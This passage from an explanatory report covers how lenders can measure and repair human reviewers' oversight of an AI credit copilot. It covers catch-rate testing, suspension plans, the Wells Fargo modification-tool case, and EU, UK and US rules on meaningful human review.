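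Planted errors cover only mistakes that someone thought of. If the copilot has begun to misread a new tax form, no test file will include that error until somebody notices it. Blind re-review can find the error because it uses real files, and it also shows how often the copilot is wrong.

The second reviewer receives the documents as they stood on the day of the decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced a similar step for firearms evidence, in which the second analyst does not know the first one's findings. In a loan file, edited memos, corrected figures and override reasons can reveal the earlier answer, so the lender has to remove them. It should keep facts that the first reviewer learned from the applicant. For example, it would keep "The landlord has offered a five-year renewal" but delete "so I am comfortable approving".

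Blind re-review takes a lot of time because real errors are scarce. If the copilot is wrong in 5% of files, the lender must re-review about 600 random files to find 30 errors. At the 42 minutes per file assumed earlier for work without the copilot, that is 420 hours, or 60 working days for one person. If the first reviewers had caught 18 of the 30 errors, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 40% and 75%.

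A lender can save time by re-reviewing all the overrides but only a sample of the accepted recommendations. In the invented lender's January, reviewers accepted 950 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and made 50 overrides, 30 of them catches. A sample of 300 accepted files would contain about 6 missed errors, which gives an estimate of 19 in all 950. With the 30 catches among the overrides, the estimated catch rate is 30 / (30 + 19) = 61%. This takes 350 re-reviews instead of 1,000, but because the estimate is based on only 6 missed errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 42% or as high as 81%.

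The lender can also concentrate on files where errors are common. In the earlier routing example, the copilot's recommendations were wrong on 15% of files with facts outside its data, so 200 of those files would contain about 30 errors. The result would apply only to that kind of file.

### Settling disagreements when nobody knows the right answer

Second assessors make mistakes too. Suppose that, in the sample of 600, they notice 24 of the 30 wrong recommendations but wrongly reject 3% of the 570 right ones. Those 17 or so mistaken objections would make up about two in five of their disagreements with the copilot. Treating every disagreement as a copilot error would make both the copilot and the first reviewers look worse than they are.

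A third person or a small panel should therefore decide, with access to the documents and both lines of reasoning. The lender can label the answers A and B to hide which came from the copilot. Whoever decides then applies the earlier definition of a wrong recommendation. If both answers are defensible, the copilot wasn't wrong.

Some cases will stay unresolved, and the lender should show how much they could change the catch rate. If the panel confirms 30 errors, of which reviewers caught 18, the catch rate is 60%. If another 10 cases are unclear and reviewers accepted the recommendation in all of them, the rate could be as low as 18 / 40 = 45%. Agreement between two underwriters doesn't prove a recommendation right, because both can overlook the same lease. The lender can estimate how much the second assessors miss by planting a few errors in their cases.

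Repayment records can't settle these cases, because one default proves little and declined applicants have no loan to repay. The answer may also come too late, since the bakery's seven-year loan might fail in year four, when the lender may have a different copilot and team. Repayment records are more useful later as a check on the panel. If the panel judged well, the approvals it called wrong should default more often over several years than those it called right.

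### Working without the copilot

A low score on planted errors doesn't show whether reviewers trust the copilot too much or no longer know how to find the error. The lender can separate these explanations by giving them similar files with and without the copilot's output. In this invented example, the problem in every file is a one-off payment counted as regular income:

| | Found with the copilot | Found without it | Likely explanation |
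|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 40% | 85% | Reviewers can find the problem but accept the draft |
| Team B | 40% | 45% | Reviewers lack the skill or the time to find it |

The lender can also test reviewers on real applications by withholding the copilot's output on randomly chosen files until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It should do this before telling the applicant anything, so that a third person can look at any disagreement. Choosing files at random is better than turning the copilot off every Friday, because Friday's files may be easier or harder than the rest.

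Longer periods reveal other things, such as how many files the team could handle if the copilot failed. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), suggests being able to switch to a manual process when a system fails. It also lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to make sure reviewers' input is meaningful.

There is little evidence on working without the tool, and none of it comes from lending. UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes an accounting firm whose staff struggled after relying on automated software. Their manager still found the software highly beneficial and thought that complacency had caught his team off guard. The colonoscopy studies described earlier have conflicting results on whether such skills fade, and they don't rule out that alternating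 between working with and without the tool is itself harmful. The first few files without the copilot may also go badly because the routine is unfamiliar, so the lender should look at later ones separately.

Another possible explanation for Team B's 45% is that its members never had the skill. Only an earlier measurement can rule that out. A lender that has not yet introduced its copilot can take that measurement by giving reviewers the test files in the weeks before launch.

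## Investigating a warning and repairing the review

Suppose a control chart signals in month ten that reviewers are overriding the copilot less often. The lender doesn't yet know whether the log is faulty, the copilot has improved or reviewers have stopped catching errors. It should first save the logs and a copy of the current version of the tool, because an update could overwrite them. It should then test the explanations that can be checked quickly before spending weeks on the others.

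The order below is a matter of judgement, and the triggers are illustrative. A lender would set its own.

| Step | Illustrative trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the data | A chart signals, or two applicants complain of the same error in a month | Underwriting manager |
| 2. Look for changes in the tool, loan mix, policy and staff | A hand count confirms the signal | Credit risk manager |
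| 3. Measure the catch rate | No documented change fully explains the signal | Quality-control team, which doesn't report to the underwriting manager |
| 4. Limit or suspend the copilot | Reviewers catch fewer than 40% of at least 60 planted errors | Chief risk officer, though the credit risk manager can pause one loan type for two days |
| 5. Find affected applicants | Blind re-review confirms three wrong decisions of the same kind | Head of compliance, with a separate team checking the count |
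| 6. Repair the cause | The tests point to a cause | Head of lending, who controls quotas and staffing |
| 7. Retest | One month and six months after the repair | Quality control runs the test, and the chief risk officer lifts the limits |

If an error might cause a borrower to lose her home, the lender should halt the foreclosure on the day it finds the error and measure the catch rate afterwards.

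### From a signal to a measured catch rate

To check the data behind a fall in the override rate, someone reads 50 files from before the fall and 50 from after it, and compares each decision with its log entry. After a screen update, the system may have started recording a reduced loan amount as an edit instead of an override. The override rate would then fall even though reviewers were behaving as before.

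The lender can then run a few hundred old applications through the current copilot. If the recommendations differ from the original ones, the tool has changed, even if the vendor announced no update. The lender also compares override rates within each loan type and checks for policy changes, such as a lower minimum ratio.

New staff can produce a false alarm too. Suppose a team's override rate drops from 8% to 6.5% after newcomers take on 30% of the files. If long-serving reviewers still override 8% of their files and the newcomers override 3% of theirs, the newcomers account for the whole drop. Nobody's habits have changed, though the newcomers may need training.

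Finding a change that could explain the warning doesn't rule out weaker review, because a better tool can itself lead people to check less. Unless the change explains the whole signal, the lender needs planted errors and blind re-review to measure the catch rate. The table's 40% trigger is the catch rate below which review stopped paying for itself in the earlier example, where reviewers made 50 false overrides a month. With only 20, the break-even rate would be 28%, so each lender has to work out its own. A lender with no earlier measurement can't tell whether its catch rate has fallen, but it can still tell whether the rate is too low.

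### Limiting or suspending the copilot

Switching the copilot off can make decisions worse. In the invented lender's worst month, the copilot is wrong in 50 of 1,000 files, and 60 decisions are wrong after review. If the same reviewers are wrong in 10% of files when they work alone, switching the copilot off would raise the number of wrong decisions from 60 to 100. The lender can estimate the reviewers' error rate without the copilot by withholding its output on some files, as described earlier.

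Suspending the copilot also cuts capacity. At 21 minutes a file with the copilot and 42 without, three reviewers working 20 days a month can handle 1,200 files with it but only 600 without. A lender receiving 1,000 applications a month would fall 400 further behind each month. If it withdrew the copilot from only the 300 riskiest files, the team would need 455 hours a month and have 420. Five extra reviewer-days a month would cover the difference.

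Sultan Meghji, a former FDIC chief innovation officer, recommends a similar graduated approach in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. A bank would first slow the system, then restrict it, then require human approval, and only then stop it. If a person already approves the copilot's output, the middle steps might mean withdrawing the copilot from one loan type or hiding its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own.

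Problems with AI agents need a faster response. Meghji gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated a dormant program in August 2012 and lost $440 million within 45 minutes. A lending agent that sends letters or starts collections may need an automatic cut-off, because a manager who has to call a meeting first will act too late.

A fallback plan should name the person who can stop the tool, the forms and calculators that replace it, and the person who tells applicants about delays. It should also cover how to handle half-finished files and when to restart the tool. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant quoted in the same article, argues that a bank can't rely on a kill switch it has never tested in production. A lender could rehearse by processing one day's files without the copilot and timing the work. The lender also needs the vendor's cooperation, because a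 kill switch on the lender's side can't restore an earlier version of the model.

The article's headline overstates how many banks lack a way to shut off their AI. In its April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals, Wolters Kluwer asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, and each answer fell into one of four categories:

| Least prepared area | Share of answers |
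|---|---|
| Regulatory reporting for AI failures | 37.83% |
| Model kill-switch protocols | 34.35% |
| Customer remediation or preparedness for attacks | about 28% |

The 72% is the sum of the first two rows. Only about a third of respondents chose kill switches, and a bank can have one and still regard it as its weakest area. Another bank might have none but be even less prepared to report failures. The survey also counted individual respondents rather than banks. It shows that many bankers worry about shutting off a failing model, but not what share of banks are unable to do so.

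### Estimating how many errors got through

Suppose reviewers caught 60% of errors before the decline and catch 20% after ten months. The copilot makes 50 wrong recommendations a month throughout. If the catch rate fell evenly, by 4 percentage points a month, reviewers missed 2 more errors than usual in the first month, 4 more in the second and 20 more in the tenth:

2 + 4 + 6 + … + 20 = 110.

| Months | Wrong recommendations | Misses at the old catch rate | Actual misses | Extra misses |
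|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 150 | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| 4–6 | 150 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 7–10 | 200 | 80 | 148 | 68 |
| Total | 500 | 200 | 310 | 110 |

Weaker checking caused 110 extra misses, but the look-back should aim to find all 310, because an applicant affected in month one has as good a claim to a corrected decision as one affected in month ten. If reviewers also wrongly overrode 20 recommendations a month, another 200 decisions were wrong, and a search of accepted recommendations won't find any of them.

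The estimate depends heavily on when the decline happened. Reviewers missed 200 extra errors if the catch rate dropped to 20% at the start of the first month, but 20 if it dropped only in the tenth. Re-reviewing 300 accepted files from month five would turn up about 6 errors if the rate was still 60% and about 12 if it was already 20%, a difference too small to date the decline reliably. The logs may make the change easier to date, for instance if they show that reviewers stopped opening leases in the week the quota rose.

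Rereading every accepted file is rarely practical. With 20 false overrides a month, reviewers accepted about 9,600 recommendations over the ten months, and one person rereading 10 files a day would need about 960 working days to review them all. In the earlier routing example, the 30% of files that involved facts outside the copilot's data contained 90% of its errors. Rereading only those files from the last four months would cover about 1,130 files and take 113 days. If reviewers missed the same share of errors in these files as in the rest, they should find about 133 of the 310 missed errors, or about one in every eight files, compared with one in 31 overall.

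If the errors share a feature, a database search may find them faster. To find more cases like the bakery's, the lender could list every loan that runs longer than the borrower's lease.

The lender should first review files where it can still prevent harm, whichever of the ten months they come from, including pending applications, recent declines and loans to borrowers who face losing their property. A wrong approval is harder to undo. The bakery may already have spent the money, but the lender can still ask about the lease and agree a different payment schedule before the owner misses a payment.

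### Wells Fargo's faulty modification tool

Wells Fargo's experience with a mortgage tool shows how much a lender can undercount the people it has harmed. The tool applied a formula to decide whether borrowers in foreclosure qualified for a loan modification, a change of terms that could let them keep their homes. The official record does not describe the tool as AI.

One input was the attorneys' fees for the foreclosure. HAMP, a US Treasury programme to help struggling homeowners, capped the fees that the calculation could include. According to the *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021), which Ethan Ryder and other borrowers filed, the software added the cap to the actual fees. In a hypothetical case with a $2,000 cap and $1,500 in fees, it would have counted $3,500. The bank didn't charge borrowers the inflated fees, according to HousingWire's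 *Wells Fargo reveals software error wrongly denied much-needed mortgage modifications*, but the higher figure made some borrowers who qualified for a modification appear ineligible.

The US consumer finance regulator's *Consent Order* (CFPB, 2022) dates the error from at least 2011 to April 2018. The bank noticed the error in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it had not affected borrowers' chances of a loan modification. The bank tried to correct the calculation, but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked and that some borrowers were still not being offered modifications as a result.

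*Hernandez v. Wells Fargo Bank, N.A.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) recounts that the bank denied Alicia Hernandez a trial modification and foreclosed on her New Jersey condominium in 2015. In 2018 it sent her a letter about the miscalculation and a cheque for about $15,000.

Fortune (2018) reported the bank's first public count in August 2018, after an internal review, and another Fortune (2018) article gave a higher one that November. The number went on rising as borrowers sued:

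| Date | Affected borrowers |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | The bank had wrongly denied about 625 people and foreclosed on about 400 of them |
| November 2018 | About 870 denials and 545 foreclosures |
| Late 2020 | 505 foreclosed borrowers in a settlement, and 741 more whom the bank identified shortly after the court approved it |
| August 2021 | About 1,830 others, whose homes the bank had not sold in foreclosure |
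| December 2022 | About 3,200 mortgage accounts with wrong outcomes, by the CFPB's count |

The first count was too low partly because it stopped too early. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo says error cost more people their homes than first thought* reports that the August figure covered foreclosures up to October 2015, when the bank believed it had corrected the problem, while the November figure covered them up to April 2018. A look-back that ends on the date of a repair can miss people if nobody has tested the repair.

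The bank set aside $8 million in August 2018. It later agreed to settlements of $18.5 million and $21.9 million for the two groups of foreclosed borrowers and $12 million for the others. The CFPB put compensation for this error at about $77.2 million, which may include some of those payments. In September 2021 the OCC fined the bank $250 million, but for wider failures in its help for struggling borrowers and for breaching a 2018 order (OCC, 2021).

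The $12 million settlement ranked borrowers by harm. It proposed $19,000 each for borrowers who had sold their home in a short sale, $13,000 for those whose home another company had foreclosed on, and $1,000 for those who had later received a modification. A lender could use a similar ranking to decide which files to reopen first.

The official findings concern the software and the controls around it. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) attributes the failures to errors in the decision tools, inadequate controls, weak independent oversight and audits that left out parts of known problems. Neither regulator found that employees had deferred to the tool. If employees could see the fees, one who recalculated them might have noticed the mistake, but that is an inference. Because the same formula ran on every file, testing it on a few cases with known answers would have found the error more reliably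 than asking reviewers to be more alert.

The OCC's remedies apply fairly directly to copilots. The bank had to decide whether to hold foreclosures until it had compensated affected borrowers, and it had to provide independent oversight of the people who judged which borrowers had been harmed. It also had to test each tool change afterwards to confirm that it had worked as intended, and to consider the combined effect of several errors. Combined effects were a real possibility because, as the court notes, a different mistake in a loan-decision tool had caused about 184 wrong denials in 2013 and 2014. The OCC ended the order in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*.

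### Choosing a repair

Tests with and without the copilot help a lender choose between repairs.

| Repair | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Reviewers miss the error even without the copilot and with enough time | It does little for people who know how to check but don't |
| Lower quotas | The required checks don't fit into the time allowed | Reviewers may spend the extra time without finding more |
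| Redesigned review | Reviewers find the error alone but miss it after seeing the recommendation | The effect may fade as the new form becomes routine |
| Full automation | Reviewers add too little value even after other repairs | Nobody can add facts that the copilot lacks |

A lender should look at quotas first. Neither training nor a new screen will fit 15 minutes of document checks into a 7-minute review. Lower quotas are expensive, though, and Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters suggests that extra time alone may not be enough.

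Retraining is probably the easiest repair to arrange, so it is tempting even when lack of skill isn't the problem. Wolters Kluwer argues that training alone can't fix automation bias. It recommends review steps that take some effort, clear accountability for overrides, and performance measures that reward good decisions as well as fast ones. Wolters Kluwer is a vendor and its survey didn't test these repairs, but its advice fits the evidence from lending that pay and targets change how loan officers behave.

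Human review is worth comparing with full automation because bad review can be worse than none. At the earlier values of $2,000 for a catch, $400 for a false override and $20 for a review, reviewers who correct 10 errors and make 20 false overrides cost the lender $8,000 a month more than accepting every recommendation would. Restoring the catch rate to 60% would turn that loss into a monthly gain of $32,000. If the repair doubled the cost of each review, the gain would fall to $12,000, and the lender would need a catch rate above 48% to do better than automation.

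The answer can differ by loan type. The automated system outperformed underwriters on car loans, while suppliers' discretion improved payment among obscure customers. A lender might automate standard renewals, where the law allows it, and use the time saved to review loans like the bakery's. It would still need the random checks and appeals described earlier.

### Retesting the repaired process

If a lender singles out a team after an unusually bad month, the team will probably do better the next month even without a repair. To avoid crediting the repair with that improvement, the lender can introduce the repair for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers and give both halves the same mix of new test files. Each half needs as many planted errors as one round of the tests described earlier.

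The retest also has to include files the copilot got right, because reviewers who have just been through an investigation may start overriding too many correct recommendations. In the earlier example, 100 false overrides a month canceled the whole gain from 30 catches.

If the lender also changed the copilot, it should run the new version on the files that exposed the original fault and on some new files of the same kind. The chief risk officer can then lift the limits one loan type at a time, starting where a mistake would do the least harm. The six-month test should use fresh files and the normal quota, since reviewers may have passed the first test while they still had extra time and their managers' attention.

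## What law and bank supervisors require of human review

None of the rules described here sets a minimum share of a copilot's errors that reviewers must catch. Those that call for a human reviewer specify someone who is competent to judge the decision and has the authority to change it. Some of these duties already bind lenders, and others start in 2027. The American guidance that deals most directly with copilots isn't binding. The table shows the rules as they stand in December 2026.

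| Rule | Who it applies to | Status | What it means for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make significant automated decisions about people | In force since May 2018 | Restricts decisions without real human involvement |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer lenders | National rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Applicants can ask a person to review an assessment that involved automated processing |
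| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Makers and users of high-risk AI | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Tools must allow oversight, and lenders must assign competent people to it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Organisations that make significant automated decisions about people | In force since 5 February 2026 | Safeguards apply unless human involvement is "meaningful" |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Creditors of every kind | In force | No duty to use a human reviewer, but reasons for a denial must be specific and accurate |
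| US model risk guidance | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets | Issued 17 April 2026, not enforceable | Independent experts should challenge models, but generative and agentic AI are outside its scope |
| US examiner framework for AI | Examiners of national banks and federal savings associations | Issued 4 November 2026, creates no new duties | Examiners may ask whether review is more than a formality |

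### When a credit score counts as a decision in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A lender may automate such a decision only if that is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the contract exception, so a lender that relies on it should check the current text.

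These rights belong to natural persons. The bakery's owner has them if she borrows in her own name, but a limited company does not.

Involving a person in the decision can keep a lender outside Article 22, depending on what that person does. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, treat a decision as automated if someone routinely applies the computer's result without any actual influence on it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

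In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. A lender had refused a woman a loan after Schufa gave it negative information about her. When she asked for details, Schufa told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

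The Court held that a credit bureau's automated calculation of a person's ability to meet future payments is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a lender that often couldn't say how the score was calculated.

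The judgment doesn't ban credit scores, because one of the three exceptions may apply. It also sets no percentage threshold for "strongly". It concerns a score that one company sends to another. If a lender's own copilot produces the recommendation and its own employee decides, the main question is still whether the employee has any real influence on the decision.

Workflow drift can therefore become a legal problem. Suppose reviewers at first judge every low-scoring application, but after a year decline nearly all of them unread. On paper a person still makes each decision, but the lender may be making automated decisions without the safeguards that Article 22 requires. The German process described earlier, in which advisers were generally supposed to reject an application with a red light, comes close to automated decision-making even when everyone follows the procedure.

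Frequent agreement with the score, like a low override rate, doesn't prove that reviewers simply defer to it. Better evidence of whether they use their own judgement would be low-scoring applications they approved, with their reasons, and assessments they recorded before seeing the score.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a reviewer click "approve" or "decline" at the end. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. To show that the review is real, the lender could count the requests, record how many decisions changed, and assign each request to somebody who did not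 make the first decision.

Applicants can also ask how the tool reached its result. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer whom an Austrian mobile phone company had turned down on the basis of an automated credit assessment. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. A lender whose reviewers accept recommendations without understanding them will find it hard to give such an explanation.

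### The AI Act's duties from December 2027

The AI Act includes among the uses of AI it classes as high-risk assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for them in life and health insurance. A copilot that helps decide on a consumer loan is therefore likely to be high-risk. One that assesses only limited companies isn't, and neither is one that prices a bakery's fire insurance. A tool that performs a narrow procedural task, such as copying figures from a tax return into a form, may also fall outside the category, unless it profiles people.

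An amending law postponed the duties for these uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so no lender has to comply with Articles 14 and 26 yet.

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, usually the firm that develops the tool. It must design the tool so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the tool can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
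- remain aware of possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the tool

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The lender must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by complying with existing EU rules on their internal governance. Breaches of either article can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

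In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that this division of labour is uneven. The Act requires the provider to enable reviewers to be aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use the tool, and the lender controls that. The provider can add source links to the review screen, but it can't stop a lender from setting a quota of 60 files a day. Article 26 requires the lender to support its reviewers but doesn't mention automation bias.

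Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the law should require awareness of automation bias. Such a requirement would be difficult to enforce, because no one can tell from a wrong approval alone whether the reviewer trusted the tool too much, had no time, or faced a forgery that nobody would have spotted. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They also propose that the Act's accompanying technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI and hold providers and deployers accountable.

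Their doubt about awareness fits the earlier evidence that people sometimes notice only afterwards that they have been checking less. A training slide about automation bias would therefore be weak evidence of compliance. A lender could make a better case with named reviewers, measurements of how long the required checks take, a quota that allows enough time for them, and results from tests with planted errors.

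### What the American model guidance covers

The United States has no general rule requiring a person to review credit decisions, and its bank supervisors have concentrated on models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced 2011 guidance on models. The new guidance (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve) also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to comply with anti-money-laundering law.

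The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also apply to a smaller bank that uses many models or complex ones, or that has moved well beyond ordinary community banking.

The guidance has little direct legal force. It sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to comply. But the summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says only that non-compliance *alone* will not bring criticism. According to a footnote in the guidance, supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

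The guidance also defines "model" narrowly. At a large bank, it would cover only one part of the bakery's file:

| Part of the file | Within the guidance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Score that predicts default | Yes | It is a statistical estimate |
| Debt service coverage ratio | No | It is simple arithmetic |
| Automatic rejection of ratios below 1.25 | No | It is a fixed rule with no statistical theory behind it |
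| Drafted credit memo | No | It comes from generative AI |
| Agent that collects the documents | No | It is agentic AI |

The agencies recommend "effective challenge" of the score, meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get the model changed. They also say that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk and calls for further analysis, for example if a bank started using a score built for single-shop businesses on construction loans.

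Effective challenge concerns the model as a whole, so an underwriter who corrects one applicant's cash flow isn't performing it. A bank could follow the guidance closely without learning how many errors its underwriters miss.

### Duties that still reach an excluded copilot

The agencies expect a bank's own risk management to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover, including generative and agentic AI. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, repeated that expectation in May. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and explain their human oversight. The examiners relied on existing rules for models, vendors and consumer protection.

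The OCC announced in April that the agencies planned a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no duties. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a later request from the FDIC that mentions agentic AI, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology, so it isn't the one the OCC announced.

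The firmest duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender must generally tell a consumer its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it declines the application, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Statements such as "You did not meet our internal standards" or "your score was too low" are not sufficient.

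Businesses with yearly revenue of $1 million or less get similar protection. A larger business has to ask for the reasons in writing. If the lender also relied on a consumer credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to say so and to identify the agency that supplied the report.

These laws don't require a human reviewer, and they treat a score, a drafted memo and a person's opinion alike. But overreliance can lead a lender to break them. Suppose a copilot counts one of the bakery's debts twice and recommends rejection because the total of its debt payments looks too high. If the reviewer accepts this and copies the reason into the denial letter, the lender sends a clear, specific explanation based on a false figure. If she declines the loan for another reason but leaves the drafted letter unchanged, the letter gives the wrong reason. A lender can check for both errors by tracing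 each reason in a sample of denial letters back to the documents and the recorded decision.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

In November 2026 the OCC addressed the systems that the April guidance had left out. Its bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), accompanies a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. The US government currently uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence in general, whatever a tool's abilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC prepared it with the help of AI.

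The framework distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors a system as it runs and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. With most lending copilots, the reviewer is in the loop, while a person who watches an agent collect documents is on it.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out four illustrative tiers of risk. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier, AI-assisted underwriting in the second, summarising documents for credit memos in the third, and simple office tools in the lowest. The tiers depend on the consequences of a failure and on how much the tool does by itself, so a simple agent that can move money may rank above a sophisticated model that only drafts text.

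The third tier assumes that a person must review the output and that the result is reversible. The first assumption fails if reviewers stop checking. A memo tool that leaves out the bakery's lease might then determine the decision almost as directly as an underwriting tool. A bank that places a tool in a lower tier because people review its output should retest that review before renewing the classification.

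The OCC framework describes a reviewer more concretely than the EU does. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* says a reviewer needs the expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change, pause or halt an action, and notes that a high volume of approvals may undermine oversight. A quota that leaves 7 minutes for 21 minutes of work is an example. Crowell & Moring quote the framework's warning against reducing people's role to "a nominal click", and suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether oversight worked.

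Vendors can also change a tool's role. National Law Review's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, points out that a bank may receive new AI functions in software it already uses without appreciating how they alter the risk. Outsourcing doesn't generally transfer responsibility to the vendor, so the bank needs notice of such changes and the right to test them.

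An examiner who finds weak human review can raise it with the bank, but may not be able to demand formal correction. In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to Crowell & Moring, from 2 November examiners can issue a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention", only for an actual violation of banking or related law or for an imprudent practice that meets the financial-risk criteria. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% would not automatically qualify, but it might if the missed errors put enough money at risk or led the bank to send applicants false reasons.

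Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework also covers repairing harm after an AI failure. A bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that it has finished. Wells Fargo repeatedly undercounted the borrowers its modification tool had harmed, which shows why independent verification is useful.

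Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that the framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Legal 500 notes that the framework does consider whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for a denial notice. But good reasons in individual notices wouldn't reveal the kind of unequal treatment described earlier.

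Other regulators share the OCC's interest in human oversight. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that all three federal agencies were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions and how the banks could shut down autonomous systems. State bank supervisors had issued their own framework in September.

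### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes most credit scoring.

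The change lets lenders automate most significant decisions without relying on one of three narrow exceptions. They still need a lawful basis for using the data, and stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must also tell people about the decisions and let them present their case, have a person intervene and contest the outcome.

A British lender can therefore either automate a decision openly and provide these safeguards, or involve a reviewer and be ready to show that the review is meaningful. The worst position is to claim human involvement and leave out the safeguards while reviewers approve everything unread. A lender can check for this with the "mystery shopping" that the data protection regulator suggests.

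### Whether oversight duties protect applicants

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rely on people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests people can't do reliably.

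He draws a second objection from this, which is that oversight rules can legitimise tools that an agency should not use at all. An official who worries about a faulty tool may approve it because a person will check the results. If that person misses a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame them, which makes the vendor harder to hold responsible. The rule has then made the tool easier to adopt without making the people it affects any safer.

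Green argues that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. Under this proposal, the public could then review the justification and approve or reject it.

His argument applies only partly to lending. He was writing about public bodies, which owe citizens a kind of democratic justification that private lenders don't. Lenders also lose money when they approve bad loans, which gives them their own reason to find some of the errors. And the research on lending is less bleak than his account of human oversight, because suppliers with discretion did improve payment among obscure customers. But his first objection fits much of the evidence on reviewers, and his second describes a real temptation, since a lender can easily say that "a human makes the final decision" and the phrase reassures nearly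 everyone.

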